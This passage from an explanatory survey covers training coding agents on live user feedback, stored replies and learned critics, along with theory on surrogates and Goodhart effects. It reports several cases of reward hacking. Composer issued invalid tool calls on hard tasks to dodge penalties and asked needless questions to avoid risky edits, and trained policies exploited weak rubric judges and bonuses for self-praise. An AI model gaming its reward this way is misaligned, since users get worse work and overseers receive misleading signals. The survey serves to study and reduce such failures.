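User reactions are noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress. Older data would make training harder still. It would also increase the risk of overoptimisation, because the policy could keep moving in a direction that helped an earlier version but no longer helps.

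Cursor tested the training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare the results. Agent edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

If these are relative changes, the effects on users are small. Suppose 20% of replies had expressed dissatisfaction, the share of negative replies the Qwen Team found among its company's engineers. A 3.13% reduction would bring that to 19.4%, or about six fewer complaints per 1,000 replies. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but Cursor does not state how many updates these figures cover or give margins of error. The faster responses may also have reduced complaints, even if the code was no better.

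### How Composer avoided penalties

The first case of reward hacking that Cursor describes involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call. If success scores +1 and failure −1, an agent with a 20% chance of completing a hard task averages −0.6 for a real attempt. An invalid call gets no score, because the example never enters training. Training therefore discouraged real attempts at hard tasks but not invalid calls, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

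The second case was harder to spot because the agent was asking questions, which is sensible when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. The reward never made an unnecessary question score worse than an edit, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share, though they do not describe the new formula.

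Tab also receives a reward of 0 when it does nothing. This is often the right choice for a completion model, because the developer can keep typing. A developer who has given an agent a task is waiting for a result, so doing nothing is usually a failure and needs a penalty.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, where a cheating model gets a higher score. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They make this conditional on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases it did not. Users may well have disliked the needless questions, but their reactions did not correct the behaviour until engineers changed the reward.

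### What longer tasks do to feedback

Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours at a time in future, with users returning only occasionally. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

If a developer who now reacts to 20 short edits a day later reacts to two long tasks instead, Cursor will get a tenth as many labels. And if a task takes six hours but Cursor updates the model every five, it will have replaced the model before the user sees the work. Cursor would have to update less often or train on data from a model it has already replaced.

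Feedback on a long run may be clearer about the result, but the cause of that result may be harder to identify. Robinson (2026), who works on model behaviour at Cursor, explains in *Recursive Model Improvement* that a long run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the user rejects the result, the fault could lie in one early decision or in many later ones.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used a method that corrects individual steps. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, which makes the model more likely to make a valid call. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that step only. This gives precise feedback on one mistake in a long run, but the developer has to locate the mistake and write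 a suitable hint. A user's verdict on the finished work doesn't provide the location or the hint.

### Three ways to train on stored replies

The Qwen Team trained on the conversations it had labelled, applying each reply's label to the response before it. *The Verification Horizon* compares three ways of using these labels.

The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the recorded responses:

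loss = −average of log P(token)

P(token) is the probability the model gives to the next token in the record. The method ignores the labels, so the model learns to imitate responses users rejected as well as those they liked.

Reweighted fine-tuning multiplies each term by a weight w:

loss = −average of w × log P(token)

The team set w to 1.2 for positive responses, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones, so the model still learns to imitate a rejected response, but less strongly.

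Span-KTO can make a rejected response less likely. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response. Many other methods need a better and a worse response to the same request, but users rarely provide this comparison because they normally see only one response. In all its data, the team found only 9,253 cases where the user rejected a response and then accepted a correction.

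A span is everything the agent did in answer to one request. For each span with a positive or negative label, the method adds up how much more likely the model has become to produce it than a frozen copy from before training:

r = sum of [log P(token) − log P_frozen(token)]

It then subtracts z, a running average of r over recent spans, and calculates:

positive span: loss = −λ₊ × σ(β(r − z))

negative span: loss = −λ₋ × σ(−β(r − z))

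The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β controls how sharply the loss responds to changes in r, and the two λ values control how much positive and negative spans count. Neutral spans get the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

Suppose r is 60, z is 20, β is 0.01 and both λ values are 1. Then β(r − z) is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60. The loss is −0.60 if the user liked the response and −0.40 if they rejected it. Training can reduce the loss on a rejected response by making it less likely. If r falls to −20, the loss drops to −0.60. The curve flattens as r falls further, so suppressing a response that the model has already made much less likely reduces the loss only slightly.

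### Qwen's results

Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 54.2% with plain fine-tuning, 55.2% with reweighting and 59.8% with Span-KTO. Span-KTO scored 7.8 points higher than plain fine-tuning on SWE-bench Multilingual. On Aone-bench, an internal company benchmark, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. The scores were closer on OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software around it. Plain fine-tuning scored 62.3%, reweighting 67.0% and Span-KTO 67.4%.

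The size of the gains depended heavily on the settings. The table gives average scores on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

| Method | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | All responses weighted equally | 41.8% |
| Reweighting | Negative weight 0.8 | 44.4% |
| Reweighting | Negative weight 0.5 | 35.1% |
| Reweighting | Negative weight 0 | 37.2% |
| Span-KTO | β = 0.005 | 45.5% |
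| Span-KTO | β = 0.01 | 47.8% |
| Span-KTO | β = 0.02 | 43.8% |

Leaving out rejected responses made the model worse. The team concludes that these responses still contain useful material, which is plausible because an agent can search a project competently and run the right tests before making one bad edit. But a weight of 0.5 did worse than both 0 and 0.8, which is odd and may be partly due to random variation between training runs.

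The team chose the best settings using the same benchmarks it used to report the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. With β at 0.02, Span-KTO scored slightly below the best reweighted model. The best Span-KTO settings averaged 42.2% within one pass through the training data and 47.8% within two, a difference nearly as large as Span-KTO's whole advantage over plain fine-tuning.

The Qwen Team also varied λ₋, the weight on negative spans. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average score from 40.5% to 42.2%, which suggests that negative replies contain a useful signal. A stronger test would shuffle the positive and negative labels and train again, much as Wu and colleagues did with random bonuses. The team reports no such run, so some of the improvement could come from the different loss function rather than from what users thought.

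The team also had a language-model agent score the models' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks the models failed to solve, Span-KTO improved the efficiency score by 34.5% and the communication score by 26.5%, relative to plain fine-tuning. On solved tasks, no score improved by more than 6.8%. These results suggest that the Span-KTO model wastes less effort and explains problems better when it fails to solve a task, which a pass-or-fail test would miss. But no users tried the model, so the team can't tell whether they would complain less.

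### Using behaviour to design the reward

Companies also use behaviour data to decide what a reward should measure, without treating each user's reaction as a label. During internal trials of SWE-check, a bug-finding agent in its Windsurf editor, Cognition measured how long people waited before leaving the agent. Its partner Applied Compute reports that the two companies used this data to set a penalty for slow responses. They trained the agent on public code, not customers' code, in a copy of the Windsurf environment.

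This approach requires much less user data and can correct problems that benchmarks miss. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that its new model scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Pro but tended to overthink and check its own work excessively. Cognition gave a small group of users early access to help tune the model's behaviour. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company then repeated the later stages of training from scratch, aiming to improve the user's experience as well as the model's ability.

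Robinson describes a similar division at Cursor. In an outer loop, the company uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find what the model does badly, then designs evaluations and harder training tasks based on the results. In an inner loop, the model trains on those tasks, many of which have automatic checks. For example, an agent system builds an application and deletes a feature, and the model is rewarded for making all the tests pass again.

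Companies can also use user data as training material. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) reports that the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on users' interactions with code and agents. Such data can teach a model how developers work without indicating which results they valued.

### Direct feedback or a learned reward model?

The Qwen Team considered training a reward model on its users' replies but decided against it. The team argues that users' intentions are too varied and too incompletely stated for a reward model to capture, so the model would be only a "static, lossy proxy". As the policy improved, it would learn to exploit the difference between the proxy and what users want. The team prefers to treat users as the judges.

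However, the team's method also loses information, because it reduces each reply to one of three labels, most often "neutral". In one example from the labelling instructions, a user reads only the first line of a function and approves it, although the function would never stop running. The correct label is "positive", because the label records the user's opinion. A separate field marks the approval as unreasonable so that developers can exclude the example from the positive training data.

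Direct feedback still has an advantage over a critic, because the labelling model can read what the user said about a particular response. A critic has to predict the user's reaction from the agent's work alone. If the user writes "the height is still not restricted", the labelling model can tell from the message that the fix failed, while a critic would have to detect the failure from the code.

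Developers can also retrain a reward model on new feedback, though DeepSeek warned that this takes more resources and adds complexity. The Qwen Team's labels were fixed because they came from users' replies to earlier responses, and no user reacted to what the newly trained model wrote. Cursor's five-hour cycle does provide fresh reactions, and the Qwen Team lists online learning as a direction for future work.

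The concern about exploitation has better support. In the Qwen Team's work on web pages, a policy learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores from judges that were given only the code, screenshots or both. This did not happen with a judge that operated the page in a browser, so giving a learned judge more information can prevent a particular exploit. Shum and colleagues' critics had similarly mixed results as rewards. Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions show that a policy can also exploit rewards based on live user reactions.

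The main argument for a critic is that it can score work that no user has judged. This would help with the great majority of production segments, which have no outcome label, and even more with reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. If an agent makes ten attempts at a request, the user will normally see only one, but a critic can score all ten. Cursor's huge number of users can partly make up for the lack of user feedback on the other attempts, but training directly on live reactions would be much harder for a project with as little data as Wang and colleagues had.

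But a critic's scores may be wrong for unlabelled work, where they are most useful and hardest to check. On production data, Wang and colleagues tested their critic only on work that had reached a pull request, and nobody has reported how well it recognises work that users abandoned. In reinforcement learning, the critic would also have to score attempts by a policy that keeps changing.

Both companies also use learned judges. The Qwen Team wrote the rubric for its behaviour scores specifically to assess runs without user replies. Robinson showed smaller models derived from Composer 2.5, including ones labelled "Reward" and "Judge", that help to train later models. This shows that a company with abundant live feedback still finds learned rewards useful. It is not evidence that an outcome-trained critic works, because Robinson did not explain whether the reward model learned from user behaviour.

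Neither Cursor nor the Qwen Team appears to have published a direct comparison between training a policy on user reactions and training it against a critic that learned from those reactions. To make that comparison, researchers would train one policy each way, using the same reactions, and then randomly assign users to the two policies.

### What A/B tests and private benchmarks leave out

A/B tests are much better than deployment records of merges and surviving code at showing whether a new version caused a change in outcomes. The company assigns users to versions at random, so differences in users and projects tend to balance out. If users of the new version complain less in a large test, the new version probably caused the reduction. The test does not show which part of the new version was responsible, and it covers only the outcomes that the company measures.

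Cursor measures "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed periods, and uses a language model to judge whether users' replies express satisfaction. Both measures depend on how carefully people check the code. If a new version writes more convincing explanations, users might keep more faulty code and complain less. A randomized experiment would correctly show that the new version caused these changes, but the company could wrongly conclude that the code had improved.

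Acceptance also depends on the user's experience. Cursor found that the acceptance rate for an agent's code rises by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience. An A/B test can balance experienced users across versions, but a simple comparison of two products' acceptance rates doesn't account for differences in their users' experience.

Windsurf uses another measure, the average number of lines of code per user per day that the agent writes and the user accepts and keeps. Unlike a success rate for individual tasks, it captures whether people continue to use a model. But it also favours long code. If two agents fix the same bug and users keep both fixes, the agent that writes 40 lines scores higher than the one that writes 15.

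Cursor bases its private benchmark, CursorBench, on real sessions from its engineering team, so the tasks are closer to everyday work than those in many public benchmarks. However, its engineers may not be typical users, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Robinson said that Cursor keeps its own codebase, the source of most of the tasks, out of training. But Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of that codebase. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size, and Cursor left CursorBench out of the published results.

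Qwen's largest gain, 13.3 points, was on Aone-bench, which came from the same company as the user replies. Training on work that resembles the test can raise a model's score, so users elsewhere may see a smaller improvement. However, a company's model does not always score highest on the company's own benchmark. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Grok 4.7 scores 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 51.8%.

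Bad code can also affect people outside the test. A developer may be satisfied with an agent's work while a colleague spends longer reviewing it or another team has to maintain it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of Cursor's effect on software projects, notes that earlier research had found security vulnerabilities, poor performance and greater complexity in AI-written code, although mostly with older tools. A user may not notice such problems before sending the next message.

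The delay before outcomes appear is the hardest limit to remove. A model updated every five hours goes through more than 30 versions in a week, and about half of the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found came after more than a week.

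## Theory: when a prediction can stand in for a late outcome

A critic lets developers score the work now and use the score as a stand-in for what later happens to the code. Medical researchers do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by tumour size because survival takes years to measure. They call such an early measure a surrogate. Statisticians have worked out when a surrogate gives the right answer, and their conditions apply to critics too.

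### What the early record must contain

Suppose a company gives a new version of its agent to a random half of its users. It wants to know how the new version affects the share of changes that need no repair within six months. Let W be the version, S the early record (the trajectory and the code), X the background, such as the project and the request, and Y the late outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed this criterion in 1989:

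Y ⊥ W | S, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once we know the record and the background, learning which version produced the record must not help us predict the outcome any better. The version then affects the outcome only through the early record.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn this criterion into a method. From older data that include the late outcomes, they estimate:

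μ(s, x) = average Y when S = s and X = x

This prediction is the surrogate index, and an outcome-trained critic is an attempt to learn it. The new version's effect on Y equals the difference between the two groups' average predictions if a second condition, comparability, also holds. Comparability requires that the relation between record and outcome be the same in the older data as in the experiment, and that the older data cover every kind of record the experiment produces.

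Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that raised employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They estimated the index at three other sites, applied it to only the first six quarters of the programme's results, and got 6.1 points. Taking the average effect over those six quarters as the long-run effect gave 11.7 points, because the benefit faded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes practice in industry, calls that shortcut an "autosurrogate". The index still needed enough early data, since it gave only 1.1 points with one quarter of results.

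Coding agents have an advantage here because they affect a project only through their actions. A complete trajectory should therefore contain nearly everything through which a new version of the agent could change the outcome. But the critic has less information than that. Wang and colleagues' critic drops the oldest text from long segments and can't run the code.

A hidden common cause can also break Prentice's criterion. Easy tasks tend to produce both short records and code that lasts. If a new version of the agent takes fewer steps but writes no better code, a critic that has learned this pattern will still predict that its code will last longer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates.

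A treatment can even improve the surrogate while making the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

### How a new policy breaks comparability

Suppose a critic learned from last year's agent, which ran the full test suite only when it was working carefully. Code survived in 80% of segments with a full test run and 50% of those without one. The company now compares two versions of a newer agent. Version A runs the full suite in 40% of segments and version B in 90%. The critic predicts these survival rates:

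A: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

B: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

But the newer agent runs the tests by habit and often ignores failures. For both versions, survival is actually 60% with a full run and 56% without, so the true rates are 57.6% for A and 59.6% for B, a gain of 2 points instead of 15. Prentice's criterion holds in this experiment, because survival depends on whether the tests ran and not on the version, but comparability fails, because the relationship between test runs and survival has changed since last year.

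Using the critic as a reward makes this failure more likely, because the policy drifts away from the records that the critic learned from.

Athey and colleagues also derive limits on the bias from failed comparability. If the index is wrong by at most 5 points for any record and each version gets half the users, the estimated effect can be off by at most 10 points. The error can reach that limit only if the records reveal which version wrote them, so that the critic can overrate one version throughout and underrate the other. If the two versions write similar records, most of the error cancels out. Developers can't count on this cancellation, because Wang and colleagues' critic can probably distinguish Claude Sonnet's work from Claude Opus's.

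A company can test a critic on versions old enough to have late outcomes. If knowing the version still helps predict the outcome after accounting for the critic's score and the background, the score has missed part of the effect. Wang and colleagues report no such test. Even a critic that passes may fail on the next version, especially if that version was trained against it.

### Labels that exist only for merged work

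Late outcomes such as bug fixes and reverts exist only for work that reached a merge. A critic trained on them learns the success rate of labelled work, which differs from the overall rate by:

error = share unlabelled × (success rate of labelled work − success rate of unlabelled work)

In the earlier example, users submitted 25 of 100 segments, 20 good and 5 bad. If all 25 got labels, 80% of the labelled segments are good. If 30 of the other 75 segments were also good, a rate of 40%, the true overall rate is 50%. The error is 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 30 points. In practice nobody knows the 40%, and the labels alone are compatible with any overall rate from 20% to 95%.

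Reweighting can correct some of this by giving each labelled segment a weight of 1 ÷ its probability of getting a label. If half of bug fixes and a tenth of documentation changes get labels, for reasons unrelated to their quality, weights of 2 and 10 restore the original mix of the two.

Reweighting can't help when users act on something the log doesn't contain. Suppose the critic can't distinguish any of the 100 segments from one another, but the users ran the program and saw which ones worked. Based on the log, every segment had a 25% chance of being labelled, so each labelled one gets a weight of 4. The 20 labelled good segments count as 80 and the 5 labelled bad ones as 20, so the estimate is still 80%.

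*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies this problem when several people make the decisions. Differences in how strict they are can help. If pull requests reach maintainers more or less at random, a lenient maintainer will merge some work that a strict one would reject, and we can then see how that work turns out.

Some work has no chance of getting a label because every maintainer would reject it. Reweighting can't fix this, because the labeled examples include no such work. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model can only extrapolate to such cases, and that its predictions may be wrong.

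The gap can also reinforce itself when a critic influences which work users submit, as in OpenHands' product. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses models that are retrained only on outcomes from the cases they accept. In a lending version of its simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only a tenth of them. After retraining on their repayments, it predicts that the other nine-tenths would default, with the highest confidence its settings allow.

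They fix this by assuming nearly the worst for unlabelled cases, within a known range for the chance of success. They prove a bound on how far each retraining can then end up from what full labels would have produced. The bound loosens as the unlabelled share grows and as the range widens. With survival labels on about 4% of segments and no information about the rest, it would guarantee very little. User replies could narrow the range, but only if somebody first established how well the replies track success.

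### One label for several segments

When every segment in a pull request gets the same merge label, more data can remove only part of the resulting error. For an average of n independent labels:

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Suppose an agent often leaves a feature half-finished, the user asks it to continue, and projects merge 80% of the resulting pull requests. The half-finished segments then have an average label of 80%. The standard error of that average is 4 points with 100 examples and about 0.1 with 100,000. But if projects would have merged only 30% of this work without the user's follow-up, the estimate is 50 points too high at either sample size.

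Averaging would work if the other segments in a pull request were unrelated to the one being scored. Their effects would then raise or lower the labels of good and bad segments equally, so the comparison would be correct. Repairs violate this condition because they tend to follow bad work.

One possible remedy is to score each segment by how much it changes the predicted chance of a merge. If the chance falls from 60% to 40% after the half-finished segment and rises to 80% after the repair, the two segments get −20 and +40 points. This requires accurate predictions at every stage of a conversation, and getting them becomes the main problem.

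### Picking the best of eight

Suppose that a critic has none of these biases and its only fault is random error:

score = true value + error

Assume that the error is independent of the true value, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value of an attempt with a known score:

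expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error varies as much as the true value, an attempt that scores 2 has an expected true value of only 1. For the top-scored of K attempts, this leads to:

expected true value = r × m(K)

Here the unit is one standard deviation of true value, r is the correlation between score and true value, and m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. m(8) is about 1.42.

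An AUC has to be converted into r. If an attempt succeeds when its true value is above the median, so that half of all attempts succeed, then:

AUC = 1/2 + (2 ÷ π) × arcsin(r ÷ √2)

The best AUC that Wang and colleagues report for survival is 0.69, which gives an r of about 0.42. On average, the top-scored of eight attempts is therefore 0.42 × 1.42, or about 0.59, standard deviations better than the average attempt, compared with 1.42 for a perfect critic. Its chance of success is about 73%, up from 50%. But its score averages 3.4 on the same scale, so about five-sixths of its apparent advantage is error.

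The 73% is probably too optimistic for a real critic, because the reported AUC does not compare attempts at the same task.

In this model, more attempts always raise true quality, though each adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues point out that the model therefore can't explain a fall in true quality. If quality falls, either the error has a different distribution or something other than random error is causing the fall.

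### How far selection can move a policy

Picking the best of K attempts changes what the user receives, so in effect it creates a new policy. Researchers measure its distance from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-K selection:

KL ≤ log K − (K − 1) ÷ K

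With eight attempts, the limit is 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At that limit, outputs become about 3.3 times as likely, as a geometric average.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, although researchers had often treated it as exact. In the paper's example, a model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with a probability of one half. Picking the best of eight attempts moves this model by only 0.67 nats, and no number of attempts can move it by more than 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are very unlikely, as with an agent's long trajectories.

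Picking the best of K attempts also can't make any output more than K times as likely. If an agent uses a certain trick in one run in a million, picking the best of eight raises that to at most eight in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. It could make the trick appear in nearly every run, a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from the original policy. Selection would need about 2.7 million attempts per task to move the policy that far.

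KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with selection, because a larger KL doesn't always mean more overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than selection to achieve the same improvement, and some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the score.

### Rare but very large errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. Heavy-tailed errors are extreme much more often, because the tail of their distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains something that raises its score by a huge amount that varies widely and is unrelated to quality. The table gives expected true values, in standard deviations, for the same critic, which has a correlation of 0.42.

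| Attempts | Score of top attempt, normal error | True value, normal error | True value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 1.60 | 0.00 |

With eight attempts, the chance that any contains such an error is below 1%, so the results barely differ. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%, and the expected true value is lower than with eight. With 10,000, the critic almost always picks an attempt because of its error, and the result is no better than a random attempt. A test with eight attempts would show almost no sign of this problem.

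*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to the average as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, it keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

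Developers often try to keep a policy close to its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy could behave normally in nearly every run and produce an extremely high-scoring output in the rest. Its average reward would be huge and its KL divergence tiny, but its work would be no better than the starting policy's. The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

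A critic that outputs a probability can't give an enormous reward, which rules out this extreme case. But this limit doesn't protect selection, because mapping scores to the range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models for chat and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for text with unusually high scores, but using the best example in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. These results are reassuring for the two models tested, but critics that read long coding trajectories may behave differently.

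### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects error | The top-scored of eight attempts is worse than its score suggests |
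| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual work, where the old relation fails | The Qwen Team's web-page policy wrote longer and longer code to please its judges |
| Causal | Changing the measured behaviour breaks its link with quality | An agent runs tests by habit, so a test run no longer indicates careful work |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | Composer issued invalid tool calls, which carried no penalty, on tasks it would probably fail |

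The adversarial form of Goodhart's law can occur without any intent on the policy's part. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where an incentive gives the agent a new goal that only partly matches the original one, and a training reward can have that effect.

Regressional effects are the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian statistics, which here means shrinking each score towards the average. For the critic with an AUC of 0.69, developers would multiply each score by about 0.17. This corrects their expectations but doesn't change which attempt scores highest.

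Shrinking scores can't correct the other three kinds, because the relation between score and quality changes as selection or training proceeds. Developers need to collect new outcomes from the changed policy. To test for a causal effect, they could make an agent run the full test suite in a random half of segments and see whether more of its code survives there than in the other half.

Real critics are known to violate the assumption of independent error. The judge that Yao and colleagues used favoured longer runs, and Wang and colleagues' rubric-free critic seemed to misjudge Claude Opus's work. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error is independent of true value in practice.

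## Experiments on training against rubrics and learned judges

In theory, a critic's errors can make a policy worse as training goes on. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 for reward models trained on preferences, and several 2026 studies have measured it for rubrics scored by a language model. Most of these studies trained small models to answer questions about medicine, science or maths. The closest evidence on coding comes from the Qwen Team's work on web pages.

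### A stand-in for human raters

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general text instructions with preferences, then trained and tested smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers, and checked the gold score along the way.

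The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fit these curves:

best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Picking from eight answers would already achieve about two-thirds of the peak gain, with no sign of the later decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

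Larger reward models led to better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every reward model size, so the benefit came from a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so developers can't use those results to estimate how many outcome labels a coding critic needs.

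Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Penalising KL divergence worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. This weakens the Qwen Team's case for using user replies directly, since a policy can also overfit to a fixed set of preferences.

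### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They prompted a language model to write each rubric from a reference answer, giving every criterion a weight and a label of "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". A judge model then checked the policy's answers against the criteria.

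*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the weighted share of criteria met as the reward, much like the Agentic Rubrics score. A rubric can also list undesired features, and an answer earns the weight of each one it avoids.

Gunjal and colleagues compared training against rubrics with training against a judge that gives each answer an overall rating. Their best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent evidence, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics and may reward the same habits as the training did.

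### When the judge misreads a criterion

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits an answer for something the answer does not contain. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

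Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its training judge and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine, science) | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
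| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training against a judge that graded 83% of criteria correctly increasingly rewarded the policy for the judge's mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

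The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36.0%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A coding judge could make the first kind of mistake by giving an agent full credit for "runs the tests and fixes any failures" when it only ran the tests.

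Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Depending on the bias, an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it used certain words, followed a certain format, included a blessing or praised itself. They measured quality by the judge's score without the bonus.

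The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started earlier when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers. On health questions, for example, blessings were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the policy didn't begin exploiting it until step 460. A coding agent might similarly learn early to exploit a critic that rewards confident summaries, because good runs often end with one.

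The self-praise bonus did the most damage, lowering the health policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. General benchmarks don't always show such damage. After instruction-following training, the policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, while the one trained without it scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher (10.5 versus 8.5).

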